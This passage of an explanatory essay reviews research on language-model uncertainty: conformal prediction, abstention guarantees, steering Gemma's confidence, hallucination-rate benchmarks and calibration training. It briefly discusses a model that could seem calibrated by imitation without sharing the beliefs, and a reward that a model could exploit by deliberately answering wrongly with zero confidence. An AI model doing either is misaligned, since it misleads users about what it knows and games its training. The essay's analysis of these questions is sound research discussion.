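In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) use a conformal score that is half frequency and half internal signal. For the internal half, they measure how much more probable the sampled answer becomes at each layer when the network is given the question. They compute this with the network's own output layer and don't fit it to marked answers, so the score has a better claim than a correctness probe to come from the model itself. They left the conformal procedure unchanged and found that the new score gave a better trade-off between error rate and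 set size, especially when the calibration and test questions came from different subjects.

Sampling also limits the error rates the procedure can guarantee. If none of the sampled answers is right on 15 of the 99 calibration questions, no threshold can achieve an error target below 15%. Coverage does give some information about the model in this case, because a set of its samples can't contain a right answer it never produced. But this information is about what the model can answer, and the model might be unable to distinguish its right samples from its wrong ones.

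A second approach gives the user one answer and removes the doubtful parts. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, had GPT-4 split its responses into separate claims and gave each claim a score. For every calibration response, they found the lowest cut-off above which all remaining claims were true, and set the threshold from these cut-offs as before. The guarantee is that a filtered response has, say, a 90% chance of containing no false claims.

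Mohri and Hashimoto scored each claim either by GPT-4's stated confidence or by the number of times the claim reappeared in five new responses. On short biographies, filtering by the second score raised the share of responses without false claims from under a third to about 80%, while keeping around half of the claims. Their theorem also covers random scores, which they included as a baseline. A random filter can always meet the target by deleting more text, because an empty response contains no false claims.

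Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, studied the method in systems that give the model a reference text. They compared scores from language models with scores from much smaller models trained to judge whether one text supports another. The smaller models did as well or better, with less than a hundredth of the computation. A filtered answer can therefore have a valid guarantee when the answering model supplies only the claims and a second model scores them against the reference.

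The guarantee also failed when its condition did not hold. When Chen and colleagues calibrated on claims written by GPT-4 and tested on claims from other models, factuality could fall below the target. It fell sharply when they replaced some true claims in the test responses with plausible false ones. Adding false claims to the calibration data too brought factuality back to the target, but left many more responses empty.

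Filtering can also leave a response that no longer makes sense. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by selecting whole responses. The method multiplies the scores of a response's claims, accepts only responses whose product is above a calibrated threshold, and abstains if none passes. An external language model supplies the scores, and the guarantee limits the average loss across prompts. Calibration here changes which responses the user receives, but the model that writes them still doesn't use any estimate of its own.

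### When the system may decline

A system that gives a single answer or none needs a different guarantee, which concerns the share of errors among the answers it gives. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, accept any uncertainty score and test a list of possible thresholds. For each threshold, they count the accepted calibration answers $n$ and the share of them that are wrong, $\hat{R}$, and then add a margin for bad luck:

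$$\hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $K$ is the number of thresholds and $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. With 10 thresholds, $\delta = 0.1$ and 50 errors among 1,000 accepted answers, the total is 0.05 + 0.048 = 0.098, which just meets a 10% target. The method picks the most permissive threshold that passes, or reports that the target is unattainable if none does. The proof requires the list of thresholds to be fixed in advance. The algorithm printed in the paper instead tries every observed score and leaves out $K$, so the proof doesn't cover it.

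Random scores can't satisfy this kind of guarantee so easily. Suppose the pharmacist's model is wrong on 30% of questions and the target is 10%. If the scores are random, about 30% of the accepted answers will be wrong at every threshold. As Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, points out, the only valid rule with an uninformative score is to decline everything. Kotte also proves that even perfect scores require some abstention. If the model's error rate $\mu$ is above the target $\alpha$, the system must decline at least this share of questions:

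$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

For the pharmacist's model, this is 0.2/0.9, or 22%. It would answer 270 out of 900 questions incorrectly. A perfect score would withhold 200 of those answers and leave 70 errors among the remaining 700.

An abstention guarantee can be evidence that a score is informative. If the method finds a threshold for a model whose error rate is well above the target, the score very probably separates right answers from wrong ones. Coverage of answer sets doesn't show this, because the sets can be enlarged until they reach the target coverage even if the score is uninformative. But the abstention guarantee is evidence only about the score, which a learned calibrator could have produced using pharmacological information that the model lacks.

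Other abstention methods from 2026 use different scores and offer guarantees of different strengths. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the model's token probabilities according to how strongly the parts of the network thought to store facts affect the answer. It gives one guarantee about how often the system answers and another about how often it is right when it does. The second is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the model's accuracy on the calibration questions is exactly its true accuracy. The guarantee in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) holds only in the limit, as the calibration set grows.

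All of these guarantees concern whether answers are right, because the calibration labels record correctness. With other labels, the same kind of procedure can address the model's behaviour. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained probes to predict, before the model had written anything, whether it would answer or decline. They used a probe's prediction only when its score was above a threshold at which 90% of its validation predictions had been correct. On three datasets, this produced predictions for between 15% and 83% of prompts, and more than 90% of those predictions were correct. The same approach failed to predict whether the model's answers would be wrong. A high score from one of these probes is a well-supported forecast that the model will decline, but it doesn't establish that declining is the right response.

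### Ninety per cent on average

A guarantee about average coverage can hold even if the answer sets are always wrong for some kinds of question. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. If the sets always contain the right answer for group A and never for group B, coverage is still 90%, as guaranteed. Similarly, if one in ten of the pharmacist's questions is about children, every answer set for those questions could be wrong and the 90% guarantee would still hold.

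Ideally, coverage would be 90% for every individual question. But Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) explain in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* that, without strong assumptions about the data, exact guarantees of this kind require sets too large to be useful. They can instead guarantee the right error rate within groups chosen in advance, such as medical topics.

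In a comparison on biographies of people with Wikipedia pages, Mohri and Hashimoto's older method had an error rate that varied with page views and was higher for obscure people. The group method kept the error rate steady by retaining more claims about popular subjects and fewer about obscure ones. However, it offers no guarantee for a group that nobody defined, and a new question may belong to several groups with different error rates.

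Guarantees also fail when the questions change. Kotte calibrated abstention rules on one dataset and applied them to another on which the model's error rate was above the target. In 14 of 16 cases, the error rate among accepted answers exceeded the target. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) likewise concludes that a change in the data requires recalibration, and that a stricter threshold alone can't correct an unreliable score.

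### Why the 90% isn't a credence

Someone who sees "B or C (90% guaranteed)" shouldn't necessarily be 90% sure that the answer is B or C, because the guarantee is an average over many questions. With random scores, a set of all four options is certain to contain the right answer, while a set of three has a 75% chance and a set of two has a 50% chance. These average out to 90%, but anyone who sees the size of the set has reason to be more or less confident than that.

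Two valid procedures can also return incompatible sets for the same question. Suppose the company runs one with token probabilities and another with a probe's scores, each with a 90% guarantee, and the first returns only B while the second returns A and C. The sets have no option in common, so a coherent person can't give each a credence of 0.9. At least one procedure has failed on this question, but the guarantees don't contradict each other, because each describes how often its procedure succeeds over many questions.

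The company also chose the 90% before anyone asked the question. It could have chosen 95%, which would have made the sets larger without any change in the model. The company therefore sets the number's scale, even if all the information in the score comes from the model.

Cherian and colleagues also have a method that varies the percentage from one prompt to the next, which makes it closer to a confidence score. They asked GPT-3.5 how often people need a shingles vaccine. Filtering the response to meet a fixed 90% guarantee removed almost all of it, while their method kept nearly all of it and lowered the guarantee to 63%. Within the chosen groups, about 60% to 65% of the responses labelled in that range should contain no false claims.

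The score behind the 63% is a weighted mix of four others, including how often a claim reappears in new samples and the model's own evaluation of it. The model may therefore supply much of the information in the score. But Cherian and colleagues chose the percentage so that the filter would keep at least 70% of the claims. If they had set the filter to keep only half, it would have removed more of the doubtful claims, and they could have guaranteed a higher percentage for the rest, even though GPT-3.5's confidence in each claim would have been the same.

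## Does the model act on its own uncertainty?

A company can raise or lower a conformal percentage without changing anything the model does, but a person's doubt affects what they do. A pharmacist who becomes less sure of a dose will look it up or ask a colleague, and will stop checking once they are sure again. This suggests a functional test for the use sense of "own": an uncertainty is the model's own if changing it changes the model's behavior in the way a change in doubt should.

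The test requires that changing the model's uncertainty changes its behaviour, not just that the uncertainty predicts the behaviour. The change must also be of the right kind, since damaging a network at random would alter its behaviour too. Greater uncertainty should make the model decline, hedge or look things up more often, starting with the answers it is least sure of, while its knowledge stays the same.

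The pharmacist's 0.70 fails this test as it stands, because the model answers B whatever the calibrator does. But the 0.70 might measure a state inside the model that passes. It might even be on the scale the model acts on, though that is a stronger claim and needs a different experiment.

### Giving GPT-4o a way out

Kumaran and colleagues used GPT-4o's corrected confidence scores to predict when it would decline to answer. They ran the experiment in four phases and repeated most of it on three other models. The questions came from SimpleQA, with three wrong options added to each. In the first phase, GPT-4o had to choose one of the four options, and it got 63.7% right. In the second, it saw the same questions with a fifth option, to decline, and a warning that some might have no correct answer, although they all had one. The confidence scores came from the first phase, so the option to decline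 couldn't have influenced them.

GPT-4o might decline sensibly without using any confidence, for instance by avoiding questions that look obscure. The researchers therefore compared its corrected score with three rival explanations:

- how hard the question was, measured by how often GPT-4o got it right over 20 other runs with the options shuffled
- how closely the question matched text retrieved from Wikipedia
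- features of the question's wording and topic, taken from a text encoder

They put all of these into one logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of declining from a weighted sum. A one-standard-deviation change in the corrected score shifted the log-odds by 0.99, about ten times as much as the same change in any other predictor. Raising the score by 0.1 lowered the chance of declining by about 12 percentage points.

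The corrected score predicted when GPT-4o would decline to answer much better than the other measures did, but it still left most of the variation unexplained. On its own, it had a pseudo-R² of 0.106, where 0 means no better than knowing the overall rate of declining and 1 means perfect prediction. GPT-4o's declining was also only loosely related to its errors, though a model can act on its doubts even when many of them are misplaced. It got 69.1% of the questions it chose to answer right, and would have got about 60% of the others right if its answers had stayed the same as in the first phase.

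### Why did the corrected scores predict better?

In all four models, the corrected scores predicted declining to answer better than the raw ones. For GPT-4o, with the rival factors included, pseudo-R² was 0.153 with the corrected score and 0.063 with the raw one. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that calibrated scores better reflect the model's latent confidence. If they are right, fitting a temperature only to which answers were correct also brought the score closer to that confidence.

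A more mundane explanation is that raw scores are bunched near 1. If the other three options are equally likely, a temperature of 4.1 turns raw scores of 0.97 and 0.999 into about 0.50 and 0.70. The regression assumes that equal steps in a score have equal effects on the log-odds of declining, so it can separate two answers much more easily when their scores differ by 0.20 than when they differ by 0.029. The researchers standardised both scores to rule out an effect of scale, but standardising only shifts and rescales a score, which can't change how well a logistic regression fits.

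A fairer comparison would enter the log-odds of the raw score into the regression. With two options, temperature scaling divides those log-odds by a constant, so the raw and corrected scores would predict equally well. With four options, their predictions would probably be close to equally good. The corrected score's better prediction is therefore weak evidence that it is the one inside the model.

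### Turning confidence up and down

Prediction can't satisfy the functional test, so in the third phase the researchers intervened on the model's activations. OpenAI doesn't provide access to these for GPT-4o, so the researchers used Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google.

They began with questions from the second phase that Gemma had answered correctly. They chose 25 on which its best option was far ahead of the option to decline, and 25 on which it was barely ahead. Subtracting the average activations of the second group from those of the first gave a direction, $v$. They then ran Gemma on 500 other questions and added a multiple of this direction to its activations at one layer:

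$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The push was small, at most 6% of the activations' usual size. Without it, Gemma declined about 28% of questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, Gemma declined 66.5% under the strongest push towards low confidence (negative $\alpha$) and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence (positive $\alpha$).

The change also resembled doubt a little, because pushing Gemma towards low confidence made it drop answers that were somewhat more likely to be wrong. Under the strongest push, it was right on 59.2% of the questions it still answered. Pushing it towards high confidence made it answer many more, and the accuracy figures imply that it got about 51% of the additional ones right.

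### Is it confidence or just the option to decline?

The trouble is how the researchers built the direction. They sorted questions by the gap between Gemma's best option and the option to decline, so the two groups differed in both:

| Average corrected probability | Far ahead | Barely ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Best real option | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Option to decline | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Gap | 0.52 | 0.02 |

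The option to decline accounts for 0.15 of the 0.50 difference between the gaps. The direction may therefore partly encode a readiness to choose option 5. Pushing Gemma along this direction would then change how often it chose option 5, even if the change had nothing to do with how sure it was of the answer.

Kumaran and colleagues tried to establish how steering worked using a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. They attributed 67.1% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26.2% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. But they measured the confidence shift as the change in the best option's probability minus the change in the probability of declining.

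That measure is almost the same thing as the outcome. Gemma always gave whichever option had the highest probability, so it declined exactly when the option to decline overtook the best real one. If steering raises the probability of declining from 0.25 to 0.35 and lowers that of the best real option from 0.37 to 0.30, the real option's lead goes from 0.12 to −0.05. The measured shift is −0.17, and Gemma declines. Anyone who knows the starting gap and the measured shift can work out the decision. Saying that steering worked through this shift is therefore close to saying that it made Gemma decline by making it more likely to decline.

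The researchers defend building the direction from questions that offered the option to decline. They argue that steering directions should come from the setting in which they will be used, and that confidence feeds into a decision to abstain only in this setting. They also used only correct answers, so that the two groups would differ in confidence but not in performance. When they adjusted for question difficulty, 71.0% of the effect passed through the confidence shift, or 70.5% using a measure of difficulty based on Gemma's own answers.

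These replies deal with other objections. Controlling for question difficulty doesn't remove the overlap between the measured shift and the outcome, because difficulty doesn't cause it. A cleaner experiment would build the direction from the first phase, in which Gemma couldn't decline, and test it in the second. It could also check whether the same push made Gemma state lower confidence or hedge more, as real doubt would.

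The steering result still shows that some internal state controls whether Gemma answers, because a small change to its middle-layer activations produced a large and orderly change in how often it answered. The experiment does not show how much of that state is uncertainty about the answer and how much is a general tendency to abstain.

### Acting on a poor signal

The researchers also asked each model to state its confidence, in a separate call that showed it the question and its own earlier answer. The model chose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings were much worse than the corrected token probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60 compared with 0.63 to 0.75. But they were about as good at predicting when the model would decline. The table gives pseudo-R² for the second phase:

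| Model | Rival factors only | With corrected score | With stated confidence | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.044 | 0.153 | 0.148 | 0.215 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.084 | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.207 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.034 | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.055 | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.155 |

Stated confidence and the strength of the model's preferred answer together always predicted its decisions better than either did alone, so each carries information about those decisions that the other lacks. This part of the study is correlational, since it didn't involve changing the stated confidence and observing the effect. But it suggests that models act on more than the strength of their preferred answer.

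This matters for recalibration because engineers usually want a score that picks out errors. GPT-4o's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.546, so a calibrator trained on right and wrong answers would probably give it little weight. The resulting score would leave out something that seems to affect what GPT-4o does, so it could become better at predicting whether answers are right without becoming better at predicting what the model does.

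For Gemma, the two scores together predicted declining only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.72. Kumaran and colleagues then trained a probe on activations from the first phase, taken just before Gemma gave its answer. After allowing for both scores, the activations still predicted whether Gemma would later decline, with an AUROC of 0.77. The extra signal hasn't been identified, but question difficulty, wording and the Wikipedia match couldn't account for it. Hidden knowledge of the right answer couldn't account for it either, because whatever a correctness probe picked up beyond the two scores predicted declining no better than chance.

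### One ordering, two scales

A model that declines whenever its confidence is low is using the ordering of its scores, but this behaviour gives very little evidence about their scale. For example, GPT-4o is as likely to answer as to decline when its corrected confidence is 0.77, which corresponds to a raw confidence of about 0.9998 if the other three options are equally likely. The same behaviour can therefore be described as a threshold of 77% or of 99.98%.

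The four models also declined at very different corrected scores. Declining and answering were equally likely at 0.38 for Gemma, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.74 for DeepSeek. Gemma might have been more willing to take risks, or its corrected scores might have understated how sure it was. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, declined only 4% of the time, and the researchers left it out of the analysis. They found that confidence guides declining in every model they analysed, but they only analysed models that declined fairly often.

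Instructions that set a confidence threshold can reveal which scale the model acts on. If GPT-4o is told to answer only when it is more than 90% sure, it should answer if it acts on 0.9998 but decline if it acts on 0.77. In the fourth phase, the researchers told the model to estimate silently the probability that its answer was right, answer if this was above $T$%, and otherwise choose option 5 to seek the advice of an "oracle LLM". They varied $T$ from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. They again used corrected scores from the first phase, because the threshold in the prompt changed the model's probabilities in the fourth.

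Their regression can be written as

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{decline})}{P(\text{answer})} = \frac{T - (a\,c + b)}{\tau}$$

where $c$ is the corrected score in per cent. The expression $ac + b$ is the threshold at which the model is equally likely to answer or decline. A model that acted as if it held the corrected number would have a slope $a$ of 1 and a shift $b$ of 0, so that a corrected score of 80% gave even odds at an instructed threshold of 80%. The constant $\tau$ measures how gradual the change is. If a model followed the instruction exactly, $\tau$ would be close to 0, and the model would switch abruptly from answering to declining.

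| Model | Slope $a$ | Shift $b$ | Even-odds threshold for a score of 80%, hardest questions | Same, average questions | $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 46% | about 43% | 31.0 |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | −52.3 | 67% | about 70% | 29.3 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | −8.5 | 76% | about 96% | 39.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | 1.0 | 54% | about 62% | 16.6 |

DeepSeek fits the corrected scale almost perfectly on questions with a difficulty score of 0, meaning that GPT-4o got them wrong in all 20 runs, even though DeepSeek's raw scores were so extreme that the best temperature was 29.3. Kumaran and colleagues describe the model as essentially well calibrated, but their published shifts apply only to these questions. DeepSeek was more willing to answer easier questions even at the same corrected score. On a question of average difficulty, the paper's coefficients put its even-odds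 threshold at about 96%, well above the 80% it should be.

DeepSeek also responded only weakly to the instruction. With a corrected score of 80% on an average question, it would decline about 24% of the time when told to answer only if it was more than 50% sure, and only about 52% of the time when the threshold was raised to 100%. The slope is the effect of confidence divided by the effect of the threshold, so it can be close to 1 when both effects are weak. A slope near 1 is good evidence of a shared scale only if the model also follows the threshold closely.

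GPT-4o was more cautious than its instructions required. When its corrected score was 80%, it acted as if it were about 45% sure. It may really have been that unsure. Or, as the researchers suggest, it may have been 80% sure but treated errors as worse than declining unnecessarily. The prompt may have encouraged this, since an oracle's advice is an attractive alternative to guessing.

Gemma's results depended on the prompt. With the wording used for the other models, it declined less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no significant effect. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma decline every question at a threshold of 100%. Its slope of 0.66 was measured with that prompt, and another wording might have given a different one.

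None of the four models clearly acted on its corrected scores, but the evidence against the raw scores is stronger for three of them. For GPT-4o, Qwen and Gemma, a corrected score of 80% corresponds to a raw score above 99.9%. If they had acted on the raw score, they would have answered at every threshold up to 90%. They often declined instead, so the corrected score fits their behaviour better. However, a general reluctance to answer would also make them decline, so a lower score could match their behaviour without measuring their confidence.

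### Sixteen questions about one case

If a model has a degree of belief, that belief should affect the bets it accepts and the precautions it recommends, as well as whether it declines to answer. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* tested this on nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, with 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether patients had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

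For each case, the researchers asked 16 questions in separate calls. Three asked how likely the event was and one asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 presented four decision rules in three ways each:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 10%.
- Accept or decline a bet that wins 9 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.
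- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a case is 9 times as costly as screening a healthy patient.

An agent that only maximises expected points should treat these alike. With a 15% probability of disease, the bet is worth 0.15 × 9 − 0.85 × 1 = 0.50 points, so the agent should accept it and should also screen under the other two rules. At odds of 4 to 1, the matching threshold is 20% and the bet is worth −0.25 points, so the agent should decline it and not screen.

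The researchers assumed that one hidden number $z$ lay behind all 16 responses to a case. Each decision could depend on $z$ only through

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = \alpha + \beta \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

with $\beta$ above zero, so that a higher $z$ always made "yes" more likely. They estimated $z$ for new cases from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, this ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one, or a more flexible curve, brought no detectable improvement. For the best models, the answer to a single question asking for a numerical probability recovered more than 90% of the predictive performance.

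This might not require beliefs, because the hidden number might only summarise the patient's file. Old age, diabetes and high blood pressure, for example, will shift all 16 responses the same way. A further experiment partly answers this objection. The researchers had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, then continued from each piece of reasoning separately. About half of the variation in stated probabilities for a case came from which reasoning the model had started with. Responses that continued from the same reasoning also generally predicted one another better than responses that continued from different reasoning about the same case. Each case's file stayed the same, so it couldn't explain these differences. When the reasoning changed, the stated probability and the decisions tended to change together, which is closer to what the functional test requires.

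The experiment also provides evidence about whether the models used a consistent scale. The researchers related $z$ to the model's stated probability, then worked out the value of $z$ at which the model switched decisions. Of the three models they plotted, GPT-5.6 Terra switched closest to the threshold in its instructions, however they were framed. Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B were further off, and their switching points depended on the framing. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to act under an equivalent rule, although risk aversion could also explain this. Their responses still rose and fell with $z$, so they seem to have used a consistent ordering but not a consistent scale.

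The behaviour of the strongest models, then, best matches the confidence they state, before any correction. Suppose such a model gives a patient a 20% chance of kidney disease, and a calibrator corrects this to 10% because 10% of patients with that score have the disease. If a doctor tells the model to recommend screening at 15% or above, it will probably recommend screening, as the uncorrected 20% implies.

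This agreement may arise because every prompt asked the model to reason before answering, so it could write down a probability and compare it with the threshold in the text. If so, the decision would depend on the stated number, and the number would be the model's own in the sense that the model uses it as well as has access to it. But the result might not hold when a model has to answer immediately, as GPT-4o did.

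### How often do current models guess?

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may treat their doubts differently. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from an independent testing firm, asks difficult factual questions and lets the model decline. Its "hallucination rate" is

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

The measure is how often a model answers wrongly, rather than declining, when it doesn't give the right answer. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 16 wrong and declines 24, its rate is 16/40, or 40%.

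The rates vary widely between models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The lowest rates that Artificial Analysis listed in September included 12% for G9v3-3B and 13% for G9v3-39A5B. Small differences may mean little, because in late October Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a revised question set that dropped some easy questions and corrected others. But the revision is unlikely to explain the gap between 12% and 59%.

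A low rate doesn't prove that a model can identify the questions it would get wrong, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. The lowest rate on the September list was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. DeepSeek would also have had a low rate, about 5%, in the second phase of the abstention experiment, because it declined 82% of the questions and got only 4.2% wrong. But it had answered 67.7% correctly when it had to answer every question, which implies that it could have got about two-thirds of the declined questions right.

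A high rate is also ambiguous, because the model may have no sense that it is likely to be wrong, or may have one and answer anyway. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Accuracy rose only modestly, so such a large drop can't come mainly from the newer model knowing more facts. OpenAI may have made it better at recognising what it doesn't know, or just more willing to decline. Testers could find out by requiring both models to answer every question, as in the first phase of the abstention experiment, and checking whether the newer model gets most of the questions wrong that it declines when allowed to.

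## Does training a correction into the model make it the model's own?

A developer can train the model on the corrected scores instead of keeping the calibrator outside it. The pharmacist then sees "70%" written by the model itself next to its answer. But the number still depends on marks that other people gave to past answers, and the model may not use it for anything.

### Three ways to train it in

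The most direct method is to correct the scores first and then train the model to state them. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, did this with GPT-4.1-mini:

1. The model answers each training question ten times.
2. The researchers take the most common answer and the share of samples that agree with it.
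3. They replace that share with the accuracy of past answers that had the same share. If answers with 60% agreement were right 45% of the time, the target is 0.45.
4. They add a little noise, so that the model doesn't learn to repeat a few round numbers, and fine-tune it to give the common answer with the corrected score.

They also trained a version without the third step, using raw agreement as the target. It discriminated about as well, but its ECE on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, was 0.37 instead of 0.04. So the ranking came from the model's own samples and the scale from the answer key, as is the case when an engineer rescales a score from outside.

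Training on agreement alone would keep the answer key out, but some methods that aim at the model's internal state still use it. Li, He and colleagues, in *From Sampling to Cognition*, trained two models on a score that is meant to reflect their internal beliefs. They sample ten answers to each question. If a share $s$ of them is right, with $s$ above zero, the target is

$$s + 0.25\,(1-s)\,\frac{E}{\ln 10}$$

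where $E$ is the entropy of the remaining answers, grouped by meaning. If none is right, the target is at most 0.25, and it is highest when all ten samples give the same wrong answer. Ten identical answers therefore get a target of 1 if they are right and 0.25 if they are wrong, although the model was equally consistent in both cases. The method worked well, cutting average ECE over six datasets from 0.254 to 0.064, but the target can't be a pure reading of what the model believes.

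Reinforcement learning needs no target score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason about a question, answer it and state a confidence $q$. With $c$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score, so the expected reward is highest when $q$ equals the probability $p$ that the answer is right. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.49 when the model states 0.70 but only 0.42 when it states 0.97. The highest expected reward for an answer is $p^2$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the first term, it could get the maximum reward by deliberately giving wrong answers with zero confidence.

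This kind of training compares several responses to the same question and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. It can therefore learn only from confidence values the model already produces, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. If the pharmacist's model always writes 95%, there are no responses with 70% to reward.

In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) combined these methods. They measured the spread of a model's sampled answers, corrected it with Platt scaling, and then rewarded the model for outputting a number close to the corrected value. The table compares the models before and after training, on new questions from the training datasets and on other datasets.

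| Study | ECE, familiar | AUROC, familiar | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | 0.59 → 0.06 | 0.60 → 0.77 | 0.22 → 0.19 | 0.65 → 0.70 |
| Damani and colleagues | 0.53 → 0.03 | 0.54 → 0.69 | 0.40 → 0.21 | 0.54 → 0.68 |
| Jenane and colleagues | 0.42 → 0.07 | 0.52 → 0.82 | 0.32 → 0.03 | 0.54 → 0.67 |

Training helps on unfamiliar questions too, but less reliably. GPT-4.1-mini became worse calibrated on TruthfulQA, the set of common misconceptions, with its ECE rising from 0.10 to 0.18. When Jenane and colleagues tried a squared-error reward like Damani's, but without the term that rewards correct answers, ECE on GSM8K was 0.33, no better than before training. Like a fitted temperature, a trained-in correction can therefore fail when the questions change.

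### The imitation worry

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) call a model honest if it can communicate everything it represents internally and won't misrepresent any of it. They warn that a well-calibrated model could still be dishonest in a way, because it could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs.

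*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) contains a nearly literal case, with a model in place of the person. The researchers trained a small legal model to pick the right court holding from a list. When they added probabilities from Jev, the commercial decision model, to the training targets, the small model's ECE fell from 0.043 to 0.022. This probably worked because the small model was already nearly as accurate as Jev. A much weaker model that copied Jev's confidence would be overconfident.

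Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems. They doubted that it was imitating people, because its strengths in arithmetic are so unlike a person's that copying human confidence wouldn't have calibrated it. Putting 50 examples in the prompt worked almost as well as fine-tuning, which suggests that GPT-3 already had the relevant information. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning, which seems to sharpen an existing signal as the model turns it into words.

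This reply rules out imitation of an ordinary person, but GPT-3 could have been imitating a statistician who had studied its record. Each training target was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of problem, which is what such a statistician would write. Even a correct "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low target if GPT-3 usually failed at two-digit multiplication. Lin and colleagues tested a simple formula based on the number of digits, the operation and the number format. Its mean squared error was clearly higher than GPT-3's on multiplication and division (0.177 against 0.127), but almost the same on questions with several right answers (0.297 against 0.290).

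A model that assesses itself, unlike an imitator, should have confidence that tracks its own errors better than another model's, changes when its knowledge changes, and affects its decisions.

### Does the number track this model's errors?

Training a model on accurate confidence targets doesn't guarantee that the resulting confidence is the model's own. In the substitution test by Xiao and colleagues, Qwen predicted Llama's errors better than Llama predicted its own. Even without calibration training, models rely on cues that an outsider could use. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), the stated confidence of GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama followed how famous a subject was more closely than whether the model knew the fact in question, while Claude's followed both equally.

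In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the right option. On arithmetic similar to the training problems, one Qwen model's predictions correlated almost perfectly with its accuracy (0.99). On medical topics left out of training, they correlated less with its accuracy (0.81) than with how strongly it favoured any one option, right or wrong (0.94).

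Yax and colleagues interpret this as two kinds of self-monitoring. Near the training data, a model learns its own record much as an outside observer would. Further from that data, it relies instead on the consistency of its own answers, which they call first-person metacognition.

Suppose the pharmacist's model strongly favours a wrong dose. If the correction training covered similar drugs, the model may have learned that its answers about them are often wrong, and so report 40% confidence. Otherwise, it will probably report about 95%. The 40% is more accurate, but the 95% more plausibly reflects the model's own view of the question. Training a correction into a model can therefore make its confidence more accurate by making it more like an observer's estimate.

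Yax and colleagues compared each model's predictions only with its own answers, so the first-person signal could reflect difficulty that all the models share. A stricter test could adapt the method of Blandfort and Pawar, who fine-tuned each model on only the part of its measured behaviour that other models didn't share. For confidence, the training target would be the difference between a model's accuracy and that of other models on the same kind of question. None of the calibration-training experiments in the table included such a test.

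### Does it follow the model's knowledge?

If the pharmacist's model learns the right dose, its confidence should rise on that question even if the question remains just as hard for other models. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, tested this with saved versions of open models from different stages of training. They selected questions that one version got right and another got wrong. A score based only on a question's topic or difficulty would be the same for both versions.

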